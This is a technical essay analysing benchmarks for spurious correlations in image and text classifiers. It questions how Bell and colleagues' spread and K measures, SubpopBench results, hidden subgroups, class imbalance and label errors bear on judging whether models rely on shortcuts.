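Bell and colleagues call the benchmark "IN-9L Original", which is the name of the training images, and do not name the test set. A small spread on ordinary photographs would not be evidence about backgrounds, but their results suggest that they tested on images with swapped backgrounds. Their best method on ImageNetBG is classifier re-training, which retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each class and reaches 78.22% accuracy on the lowest class. It is also the best method in the SubpopBench results for training without attribute labels, at 78.2%.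 Bell and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.16 points in lowest-class accuracy across methods, and the SubpopBench figures for 17 methods give 2.1. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the test images were different.

### A failure that every class shares

Suppose a network classifies some share $r$ of images by the background and the rest by the object, and that it always reads whichever it uses correctly. On ordinary photographs, the background usually fits the object, so we can assume that both give the right answer and accuracy is 100%. Now give each object a background chosen evenly from the nine classes. Going by the background is then right only one time in nine, by luck, and accuracy falls to

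$$(1-r) + \frac{r}{9} = 1 - \frac{8r}{9}.$$

If $r$ is the same for every class, accuracy falls by the same amount in each, so the spread over classes is zero no matter how large the fall is.

If the images had background labels, we could split each class into images whose background matches the object and images whose background does not. Accuracy would be 100% on the matched images and $1-r$ on the others, so the spread over the 18 groups would be $r/2$.

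| Share of images classified by background | Accuracy with swapped backgrounds | Spread over 9 classes | Spread over 18 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 13.5% | 88.0% | 0 | 6.8 points |
| 50% | 55.6% | 0 | 25 points |
| 90% | 20.0% | 0 | 45 points |

The second row has about the same accuracy as ERM in SubpopBench, but this doesn't show that ERM relies on the background for 13.5% of images. A network that ignored backgrounds and misread 12% of the objects would also score 88%. A researcher without background labels can distinguish these cases by testing the network on the same photographs with ordinary and swapped backgrounds. A large drop in accuracy would show that backgrounds affect its predictions, even if the drop was the same in every class.

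Real classes probably differ in how much they depend on their surroundings, since some objects appear in more typical places than others. The spread across classes would then reflect the differences between their losses, but still not the part of the loss that all nine share.

The lack of background labels also affects Bell and colleagues' other measures, including K, which measures how much better a reweighted model explains the worst group than an ERM model does. A high K is meant to indicate that a spurious correlation makes the task harder. But reweighting has no effect when all the groups are the same size, as they are in ImageNetBG, because every image gets the same weight and the reweighted model is also an ERM model. In the SubpopBench tables, the two methods have identical results on ImageNetBG for all ten performance measures. The K of −0.01 on ImageNetBG is therefore not evidence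 that the background does no harm, since K would have been close to zero even if the network had relied entirely on backgrounds.

When the researchers chose the settings on the validation set, two other methods, which weight classes by different functions of their size, also had exactly the same results as ERM. This is one reason ImageNetBG has low Discriminative Power. It makes sense not to use the benchmark to compare methods that need groups, because its labels don't define useful groups. But that doesn't show that ERM handles unfamiliar backgrounds well.

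### Can 0.65 be the spread of nine class accuracies?

The published spread of 0.65 points is also surprisingly low. With 450 test images per class and 88% accuracy, the standard error for each class is about 1.5 points. If the network were equally accurate on all nine classes, sampling noise alone would typically produce a spread of about 1.5 points, and a spread of 0.65 or less in only about one run in a hundred.

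Bell and colleagues average three runs, which would reduce the noise to about 0.9 points if the runs made unrelated mistakes. A spread of 0.65 would then be ordinary. But the runs probably make many of the same mistakes, since they start from the same pretrained network and use the same test images. Unrelated mistakes would make overall accuracy vary by about 0.5 points between seeds, but it varied by only 0.1 in the SubpopBench results.

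ERM is not equally accurate on all classes. SubpopBench reports two sets of results, which differ in how the researchers chose the settings.

| Settings chosen by | Average over classes | Lowest class | Gap | Smallest possible spread in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-class accuracy on the test set | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Lowest-class accuracy on the validation set | 87.7% | 76.8% | 10.9 points | 3.9 points |

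The second row is closer to what Bell and colleagues did. Sampling noise would put the lowest of nine equally accurate classes only about 2.3 points below the average, so most of either gap must be real. Methods other than ERM also show the gap. With settings chosen on the validation set, each of the 17 methods has a lowest class 10 to 15 points below its average.

Bell and colleagues' own results conflict in a similar way. With nine groups and a spread of 0.65, no class can be more than about 1.8 points below the mean. The best lowest-class accuracy among the methods they compare, including ERM, is 78.22%, so ERM's accuracy on its lowest class can't be higher than that. Its average over the classes would then have to be about 80% or lower, roughly eight points below the SubpopBench figure for the same procedure.

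Differences that partly cancelled in the three-run averages, because a different class came last in each run, are an unlikely explanation for the small spread. For the averages to have a spread of 0.65, a class that was 10.9 points below the mean in one run would need to score at least 13 points higher, on average, in the other two, but lowest-class accuracy in SubpopBench varied by only 0.9 points between seeds.

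So 0.65 is probably not the spread of nine class accuracies. Neither paper prints those accuracies, and Bell and colleagues do not state which numbers they used for this benchmark, only that training methods use class labels when there is no attribute. The figure could be a standard deviation over something else or a mistake, and it is not possible to tell which from the published results. Based on the second row of the table, the spread in a single run could be anywhere between 3.9 and 11.1 points. That range includes the spreads that Bell and colleagues report for Animals vs. Plants (6.47) and MetaShift (9.84), and they do not reject either benchmark for having a small spread.

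Living17, another SubpopBench dataset, shows that missing attributes do not by themselves lead to a small spread. It has 17 classes of living things, again equal in size. The network is trained on some kinds of creature within each class and tested on others. Unlike the other image networks in SubpopBench, it starts from random weights. ERM averages 27.7% accuracy but only 5.7% on the lowest class, so the spread is at least 5.5 points. Each class has only 100 test images, but a class with a true accuracy of 27.7% would almost never score as low as 5.7% by chance.

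The detailed results are the better source for these figures, because the overview table in the same paper mislabels ERM's average accuracy on Living17, 27.7%, as its worst-group accuracy. The two sources agree for ImageNetBG. Bell and colleagues did not test Living17.

### Groups hidden inside groups

A small spread is evidence only about the groups that the researcher chose. To see how much it can miss, suppose that each of $G$ groups consists of $H$ equally large subgroups. Let $a_{gh}$ be the accuracy on subgroup $h$ of group $g$, and $a_g$ the accuracy on the whole group. The variance over all the subgroups then has two parts:

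$$\frac{1}{GH}\sum_{g,h}(a_{gh}-\bar{a})^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}(a_g-\bar{a})^2 + \frac{1}{GH}\sum_{g,h}(a_{gh}-a_g)^2.$$

The first part is the squared spread between the recorded groups. The second is the variation inside them, and the test leaves it out.

Waterbirds shows how large the second part can be. Suppose nobody had recorded the backgrounds, and researchers had to use the two kinds of bird as groups, as they do with the classes of ImageNetBG. In the SubpopBench results, ERM is about 84.9% accurate on land birds and 81.3% on water birds, a spread of 1.8 points. With all four groups, the spread is at least 8.1 points. At most about 5% of the variance is between the two kinds of bird, and the rest is between backgrounds. A researcher who had only the labels might well have concluded that Waterbirds had no real worst group.

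The same thing happens on CelebA. When the test set has the same share of blond people as the training set, ERM is about 91% accurate on them and 96% on everyone else. The spread between the two hair colours is about 2.4 points, but the spread over the four combinations of hair colour and gender is at least 14 points. Most blond people in the dataset are women, on whom accuracy is high, so the low accuracy on blond men has little effect on the average for blond people.

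Recording more attributes does not help if researchers examine them one at a time. For example, a medical model could be 95% accurate on young men and older women but 75% accurate on young women and older men, with equal numbers in all four groups. Accuracy would then be 85% for each sex and each age group, so the spread would be zero by sex and by age. Researchers would find the spread of 10 points only by comparing the four combinations of sex and age.

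Alloula and colleagues cite evidence that broad categories hide differences in model performance. In a 2023 study of models that predict patients' medical risks, Movva and colleagues found that performance often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them.

Finer groups reveal more of the variation, but their accuracies are noisier. If ImageNetBG had background labels, the 81 combinations of object and background would have about 50 test images each. A researcher who suspects one shortcut can avoid most of this noise by grouping images only by the distinction relevant to it. For example, dividing the test images by whether the background fits the object would give about 450 that match and 3,600 that don't.

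### When the recorded attribute is not the cause

A difference in accuracy between recorded groups can also come from an unrecorded attribute, and it can disappear without any change to the model. Alloula and colleagues describe a case, studied by Olesen and colleagues in 2024, in which a model diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately for one sex than the other. Other researchers had tried balancing the training data by sex and altering the parts of the X-rays that differ between men and women, but neither removed the gap.

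Medical equipment caused the gap in performance between men and women. The model used chest drains and ECG wires, which are visible on X-rays, as signs of disease, and these appeared in different proportions of men and women. When researchers balanced the test images so that the equipment was no longer correlated with disease, the model performed equally well for both sexes. The model had not changed, so it presumably still relied on drains and wires, but comparing its performance by sex would no longer have revealed any sign of this.

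Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, each with a label, a shortcut attribute and a second attribute that is not a shortcut. In the CheXpert chest X-rays, the label is fluid around the lungs, the shortcut is a pacemaker and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The pacemaker indicates the right diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, and for 50% of each in the test data. The other datasets, which contain handwritten digits, celebrity faces and online comments, have the same proportions.

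A model that bases its diagnosis only on the pacemaker is an extreme case. On new patients with the same proportions as the training data, it is 95% accurate for one sex and 80% for the other, a spread of 7.5 points. On the balanced test set, it is 50% accurate for both, so the spread by sex is zero. But it is right about every patient for whom the pacemaker gives the correct diagnosis and wrong about all the others. If patients were grouped that way instead of by sex, the spread would be 50 points.

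The choice of groups also determines whether a remedy can work. The table, calculated from the training proportions, shows the effect of giving each group the same total weight.

| Groups with equal weight | Weighted share of examples in which the pacemaker gives the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 87.5% |
| Sex | 87.5% |
| Pacemaker | 87.5% |
| Sex and diagnosis | 87.5% |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 50% |
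| Pacemaker, sex and diagnosis | 50% |

The four groups defined by sex and disease status are the same size, so balancing them changes nothing. Even if a developer gave all the weight to the sex with the weaker link between pacemaker and diagnosis, the presence or absence of a pacemaker would still predict the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time. Reweighting can remove the link only if the groups are defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis.

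Alloula and colleagues tested this by training 306 models. They compared ERM with four remedies, two that reweight the groups (group DRO and resampling) and two that change the model itself. They defined the groups in up to 15 ways, including single attributes, combinations of attributes, random splits and groups in which up to half of the labels were wrong. Depending on the grouping, results ranged from much better than ERM to substantially worse.

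They explain the differences by how close each grouping can bring the training data to the balanced test data. For each grouping, they find the group weights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence can reach exactly zero with weights on all eight combinations of attribute, second attribute and label, but not with weights on sex alone.

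A difference in accuracy between men and women is not a sufficient reason to group by sex when applying a remedy. Balancing a different attribute may be the best way to make the model equally accurate for both. A small difference between men and women also doesn't rule out a shortcut. Both points are easier to see in the artificial datasets because the researchers know which attribute is the shortcut, whereas in real X-rays someone first has to notice a shortcut such as chest drains.

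### Test data on which the shortcut still works

Even well-chosen groups are of little use if the test set has too few examples on which the shortcut fails. In the earlier example, the bird's shape was right 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time. Suppose the background is right for only 92% of the photographs in a new test set. A model that uses only the background still scores 92%, and a model that uses only the shape scores 90%, so comparing averages would make the background model look more robust.

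Salaudeen finds that many benchmarks do not reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. The study derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a change in the data to reveal this. It also checks leading datasets for "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the changed data. One would expect the opposite if the extra accuracy came from shortcuts that stop working. The pattern disappears when the conditions hold, but most of the datasets still show it. The study suggests building benchmarks around events that change the data abruptly, such as a pandemic.

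In the bird example, if the two kinds of bird are equally common and the groups are water birds and land birds, the model scores 92% on both and the spread is zero. Comparing matched and mismatched photographs would still expose the problem, but this requires background labels. ImageNetBG avoids the weakness in the bird test data because its random backgrounds carry no useful information about the object, but it provides no way to sort the images into groups.

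Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for failures that recorded group labels don't identify. Many researchers had taken accuracy on the line, where models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also do better on out-of-distribution data, as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. The study shows that this pattern can result from averaging over very different test examples. Its method, OODSelect, uses a gradient-based search to find subsets of the test data in which the pattern reverses. It found such subsets across widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the standard test set.

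It may seem impossible for most of a test set to go against the overall trend, but it depends on how steep the two trends are. Say that 55% of the examples are in the subset. For each extra point of accuracy on ordinary data, models lose half a point on the subset and gain one point on the other examples. Overall accuracy then changes by

$$0.55 \times (-0.5) + 0.45 \times 1 = +0.175 \text{ points}.$$

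The average rises, so the better models seem more robust, although they do worse on most of the test set.

This comparison differs from the spread, which measures how much one model's accuracy varies across groups. But both could fail to reveal the same subset. If that subset made up an equal share of every recorded group, a model that did badly on it would lose about the same accuracy in each group, and the spread would stay small.

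A search through many possible subsets can find a reversed trend by chance. The subsets from OODSelect are more convincing than a chance result because they are semantically coherent, meaning that their examples share a recognisable feature. Once researchers have identified the shared feature, they can record it as an attribute and measure the spread again with the new groups.

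## Does a large spread mean that the model relies on a spurious correlation?

A model's accuracy can differ widely between groups even when it uses no shortcut. Suppose nine in ten patients in a collection of chest X-rays are ill, and one visible sign indicates the right diagnosis 80% of the time, for men and women alike. When the sign indicates good health, it multiplies the odds that the patient is healthy by four, from one to nine to four to nine. "Ill" is still the better guess, so the model with the lowest average error labels every patient ill. It is right about all the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. The spread over the four combinations of sex and diagnosis is therefore 50 points, even though sex is unrelated to the diagnosis.

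The cause is class imbalance, meaning very unequal numbers of training examples per label. Yang and colleagues separate its effect from that of a spurious attribute by writing the probability of a label $y$ as a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

$x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that define the label, such as a bird's shape, and $a$ for the attribute, such as the background. The middle factor differs from 1 only if the attribute gives information about the label beyond what the core features give. A spurious correlation affects this factor, while class imbalance affects the last one, $P(y)$. Bell and colleagues tested eight SubpopBench datasets, of which Yang and colleagues list only Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift as having a spurious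 correlation.

Accuracy can also be unequal because some groups are harder to classify or have more wrong labels.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model on many random training sets of the same size. For a given input, the main prediction is the label that most of these models choose, and the optimal prediction is the label that is most probable given the input. The three parts are:

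- **Bias:** 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise.
- **Variance:** the share of models that depart from the main prediction.
- **Noise:** the probability that the actual label differs from the optimal prediction.

Averaging over the inputs in group $g$ gives the group's expected error, $E_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$, and the gap between two groups is

$$E_0 - E_1 = (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1).$$

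For classification, the variance and noise terms need corrections. Variance is subtracted where the main prediction is not optimal, because with two labels any model that disagrees with the main prediction makes the optimal one. Noise is multiplied by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of models that make the optimal prediction. The formula also holds within a single label, which matters when groups combine label and attribute. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies the same kind of decomposition to deep image classifiers.

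Each part calls for a different response. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too simple to fit both groups, and a difference in variance can often be reduced with more training examples. A difference in noise means that the inputs predict the label less well in one group. Chen and colleagues prove that a model can then have equal errors in both groups only if it uses new information about the inputs or departs from the optimal predictions.

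To estimate how much more data would help, they fit each group's error to a curve, $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as the data grow, while $\delta$ contains the noise and any remaining bias. On the Adult census data, a model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and based on the fitted curves, it would be about four points with unlimited data. A second gap, in the share of low earners misclassified as high earners, would stay at about eight points. Men's incomes were also harder to predict, with an unavoidable error of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women by one method's estimate.

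A model is not always most accurate for the largest group. In a model that predicted hospital deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, white patients made up 71% of the data, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. The error was much higher for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, although their death rates were similar (10.9% for Black patients and 10.3% for Hispanic patients), so the frequency of deaths does not explain the difference.

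A spurious correlation can appear in this split as either noise or bias. In the earlier bird example, the optimal prediction follows the background, so the errors on mismatched photographs count as noise, even though equal group weights would remove most of them. If instead every photograph shows enough of the bird to identify it, the optimal prediction is right in every group, and the errors of a network that consistently follows the background count as bias.

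Waterbirds is closer to the second case. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy there from 69.1% to 89.0%, so about 20 of the 31 points of error in ERM's worst group come from birds that a network can recognise.

Noise and bias are hard to estimate for inputs as complex as photographs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Bell and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two trained models.

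### What K measures

Bell and colleagues want to measure how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task. They argue that the measure should depend on how often the label and attribute occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information, a common measure of association, reflects only the first of these. With coloured digits, for example, it would be just as high for a network given the images in greyscale, which could not use the colour.

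Their statistic, K, is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, a ratio that compares how well two models explain the same data:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the test inputs and labels of the worst group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with reweighting by group. Reweighting removes the correlation between label and attribute from the training objective, so $M_{\text{RW}}$ is less likely to rely on it.

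K is positive when the reweighted model gives the worst group's correct labels a higher probability, zero when reweighting makes no difference, and negative when it makes the predictions worse. The published values are so small that they must be averages per test example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, CelebA's K of 2.39 means that reweighting makes the correct label about 11 times as probable in a typical case.

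The bird example gives a value that we can check by hand. On a mismatched photograph, ERM gives the correct label a probability of 9/28 when the shape is right and 1/172 when it is wrong. With equal group weights the background tells the model nothing, and these probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. So

$$K = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{9/28} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1/172} \approx 1.21.$$

Bell and colleagues use different ERM models to calculate the spread and K. For the spread, they pick the best of 16 combinations of settings, but for K they train both models with one fixed learning rate until the validation loss stops improving.

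### Tests of K on altered datasets

To check that K behaves as intended, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds and CelebA and recalculated it. Strengthening the link between label and attribute raised K on both datasets. On Waterbirds they also added random noise to parts of the image:

- **Noise in the background** lowered K, because the background became less useful. A plain grey background had the same effect as full noise. When background and bird were unrelated to begin with, the noise did not lower K.
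- **Noise on the bird** raised K, because the network had more reason to use the background. The bird's outline remained visible.
- **Randomly changed background labels** made K worse at revealing the correlation, since the reweighting then used the wrong groups.

Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by group DRO hardly changed the results. The two versions of K had a correlation of 0.97 across all the benchmarks and altered datasets.

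These tests are good evidence that K responds to a spurious correlation. But none of them varied the class balance on its own, so they do not rule out that K also responds to other things.

### Benchmarks where spread and K disagree

The table adds Cramér's V, which measures the association between label and attribute on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Yang and colleagues report it for their datasets. The value for Animals vs. Plants follows from its group sizes, which are the same as those of Waterbirds.

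| Benchmark | ERM spread | K | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.61 | 2.39 | 0.31 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 1.35 | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| NICO++ | 11.14 | −0.47 | 0.20 |

Waterbirds, NICO++, MultiNLI and MetaShift have spreads within three points of one another, but their K values range from 1.32 to −0.47. On CelebA, the spread and K are both high, which fits the usual explanation for why ERM fails on blond men.

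**NICO++.** Sampling noise explains only a small part of this spread, so the groups do differ in accuracy, but reweighting makes the worst group's predictions worse. The model may still rely on a shortcut. The worst group in Yang and colleagues' results had no training images, so no weight could help it. Reweighting also gives extreme weights to the groups that are present. Yang and colleagues set aside 75 images per combination for validation and testing, so a combination with 76 images would have a single training image, which would get as much total weight as the 811 in the largest group. A network that had seen some kind of object only on grass might fail to recognise it in water because it relied on the grass, and K could still be negative.

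The negative K on MultiNLI is also hard to interpret. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.0% in Yang and colleagues' results, so training that uses the groups can help substantially. The learning rate may explain the negative K. Bell and colleagues give a rate of 0.001 for the models used to compute K, ten times the highest that SubpopBench tries for BERT. If they used it on MultiNLI, neither model may have trained well. They found similar values of K at other learning rates, but did not include MultiNLI in that check.

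Bell and colleagues also calculated K for Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. Earlier studies had found that image models do much worse on photographs from non-Western regions. K was low, which suggests that the disparity has causes other than spurious correlations and that methods designed for such correlations may do little to reduce it.

### Animals vs. Plants, a benchmark without a usable shortcut

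Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Continent and label are as strongly linked in its training data as background and label are in Waterbirds, but to use the link, a network would have to recognise the continent. They tested whether a network could do this with a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained ResNet-50. The classifier identified the continent no better than chance but was much better at telling animals from plants.

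They intended the low K of 0.22. The spread is still 6.47 points, and they count the benchmark as satisfying ERM Failure, so a dataset built to have no practical spurious correlation passes the spread test.

Class imbalance may explain the spread, although Bell and colleagues do not discuss it. Copying the group sizes of Waterbirds also copies its label imbalance, so 77% of the training images have one label and 23% the other. If this were the only cause, accuracy would be the same for both continents within each label, and a spread of 6.47 would mean a difference of 11 to 13 points between animals and plants. The paper does not report the four group accuracies, which would show whether this is the case. One of the two classes may also be harder to recognise, or a fully trained network may find some sign of the continent that the linear classifier missed.

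### CheXpert and class imbalance

CheXpert has the second-largest spread of all the benchmarks, but a patient's race and gender barely help predict the label. The classes are very unequal in size, with about 90% of X-rays in one and 10% in the other.

Published averages show how much of the problem comes from this imbalance. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, ERM was right on 86.9% of all test images, but its accuracies on the two labels averaged 72.8%. With a 90–10 split between the labels, these figures imply an accuracy of about 90.4% on the common label and 55.2% on the rare one. The worst group's accuracy was 50.2%, five points below the average for the rare label, so most of its shortfall comes from having the rare label and little from race or gender.

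Class-balanced loss, a training method that gives more weight to rare examples, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.7% in the same experiment but lowered overall accuracy from 86.9% to 79.1%. By the same calculation, accuracy was then about 79.3% on the common label and 77.5% on the rare one.

In that experiment, the method could apparently use race and gender to set the weights. Experiments in which it had only the labels provide a cleaner comparison.

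| Benchmark | ERM worst group (%) | Weights by label (%) | Weights by group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 67.3 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.2 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 65.4 | 89.4 |

On CheXpert, weighting by label alone achieves nearly all of the improvement. On CelebA it achieves about a quarter, because it gives more weight to all blond people, most of whom are women, and does little to separate hair colour from gender. The results in the last column are slightly optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose the settings for them on the test set, but this cannot explain such a large difference between the two datasets.

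*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, lists CheXpert's worst group as an example of a demographic shift. However, the figures above suggest that the change in the mix of diagnoses matters much more than that in the mix of patients.

Either a spurious correlation or class imbalance could produce CheXpert's K of 1.35. Every label has the same number of groups, so giving all groups equal weight also gives the labels equal weight. In the X-ray example at the start of this section, reweighting raises the probability of "healthy" for a healthy patient from 4/13 to 0.8 when the sign is right and from 1/37 to 0.2 when it is wrong. K is then 1.16, almost the same as the 1.21 in the bird example, even though the X-ray example has no spurious correlation and the bird example has no class imbalance.

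We can work out how large a K class imbalance could produce on its own, although Bell and colleagues do not do so. Let $\pi$ be the rare label's share of the training data, and suppose that the attribute is irrelevant and that both models' probabilities are accurate. For an image with the rare label, let $u$ be how many times more probable that image is under the common label than under the rare one. By Bayes' rule, reweighting multiplies the probability of the rare label by

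$$\frac{1+cu}{1+u}, \qquad c = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The logarithm of this expression rises with $u$ but ever more slowly, and $u$ averages at most 1 over images with the rare label. K therefore cannot exceed the value at $u=1$:

$$K \le \ln\frac{1+c}{2} = \ln\frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

It reaches this limit when the images carry no information at all.

| Benchmark | Share of rarer label | Largest K from class imbalance alone | Reported K |
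|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 10% | 1.61 | 1.35 |
| CelebA | 14.9% | 1.21 | 2.39 |
| CivilComments | 17.5% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | 23.2% | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 23.2% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| MetaShift | 43.5% | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Class imbalance alone is not enough to explain K on CelebA or Waterbirds. It could fully explain K on CheXpert, CivilComments and Animals vs. Plants, where K is below the limit for class imbalance alone, but this does not prove that it does. On CheXpert, the weak link between label and attribute and the success of weighting by label both support this explanation. K slightly exceeds the limit on MetaShift, but this is weak evidence of another cause because the limit is not strict for real networks, which are often overconfident.

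### Convergent Validity

The third requirement that Bell and colleagues set for a benchmark, after ERM Failure and Discriminative Power, is Convergent Validity. A benchmark should rank training methods in much the same way as benchmarks that test the same thing, and differently from those that test something else. They use K to decide which benchmarks are similar, and calculate a score in three steps:

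1. For each pair of benchmarks, calculate the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies on the two.
2. For one benchmark, plot its correlation with each of the others against the difference in K, and fit a straight line.
3. Take the slope of the line and reverse its sign.

Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest score, 0.41, so their correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. CelebA scores 0.34 and CheXpert 0.33. MultiNLI (−0.04) and Animals vs. Plants (−0.01) fail because their agreement with other benchmarks is almost unrelated to K. This requirement therefore excludes the control benchmark that passed the spread test.

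The evidence for these scores is weak. With eleven benchmarks, each line has at most ten points, and the points are not independent because every pair of benchmarks contributes to two lines. The result for MultiNLI is especially weak. Bell and colleagues warn that K values from ResNet and BERT are not comparable, and CivilComments is the only other benchmark that uses BERT, so MultiNLI has only one valid comparison, which is not enough to fit a line. For the same reason, they leave CivilComments out of a later analysis that matches benchmarks by K, but they still report a score of 0.30 for it.

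The score also correlates strongly with K itself (0.85 over the ten benchmarks that have both). Every benchmark with a K of 0.8 or more scores at least 0.24, and every benchmark with a K below 0.25 scores 0.15 or less. Low-K benchmarks may score badly because they do not test for spurious correlations, as Bell and colleagues conclude. But K can also be low for many other reasons, including an attribute that the network cannot detect, groups with no training data or badly trained models. Two benchmarks with low K for different reasons may rank methods differently, even if each is a good test of something. Bell and colleagues make a related point about MultiNLI, whose creators never meant it as a test for spurious correlations.

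### Wrong labels

Label errors lower a group's measured accuracy without any fault in the model. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) corrected the labels of the land birds that are labelled as water birds in Waterbirds, namely the meadowlark and wood-pewee mentioned earlier and the Eastern Towhee. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy then rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so more than a third of the apparent errors in the worst group disappeared.

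Wrong labels had also made the ordinary Waterbirds dataset look harder than a version designed to be more difficult. Jo and colleagues made that version, in which the water birds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as puffins in testing. Its labels were correct, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy on it was 91.7%, higher than on the ordinary dataset. When both versions had correct labels, the ordinary one was easier, as expected.

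Jo and colleagues do not report ERM's accuracy with corrected labels, but we can estimate how much the label errors matter. The corrected share of water birds in *Peel, Don't Whack* implies that roughly 8% of the birds labelled as water birds are land birds. Suppose ERM classified all of these as land birds when they appeared on land, and was marked wrong each time. Its accuracy on the real water birds in that group would then be 69.1/0.92, or about 75%. Wrong labels can therefore explain only about six of the 31 points of error.

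The wrong labels make the network seem somewhat more dependent on the background than it is. When a meadowlark is mislabelled as a water bird, a network that relies on the background is marked wrong if the bird is on land and right if it is on water. This widens the measured accuracy gap between water birds on land and water birds on water.

Coloured MNIST has a random 25% of its labels flipped by design, so a model that reads every digit perfectly still agrees with the label only 75% of the time. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 73.1%, close to that ceiling, while ERM's is 3.4%. The flips are equally common in every group, so they cannot make accuracy unequal by themselves. But colour agrees with the label for 80% of the training images in this version, more often than the digit does, so ERM favours colour, as it favours the background in the bird example.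 If all the labels were correct, the digit would always predict the label, and reading it would give the lowest average error.
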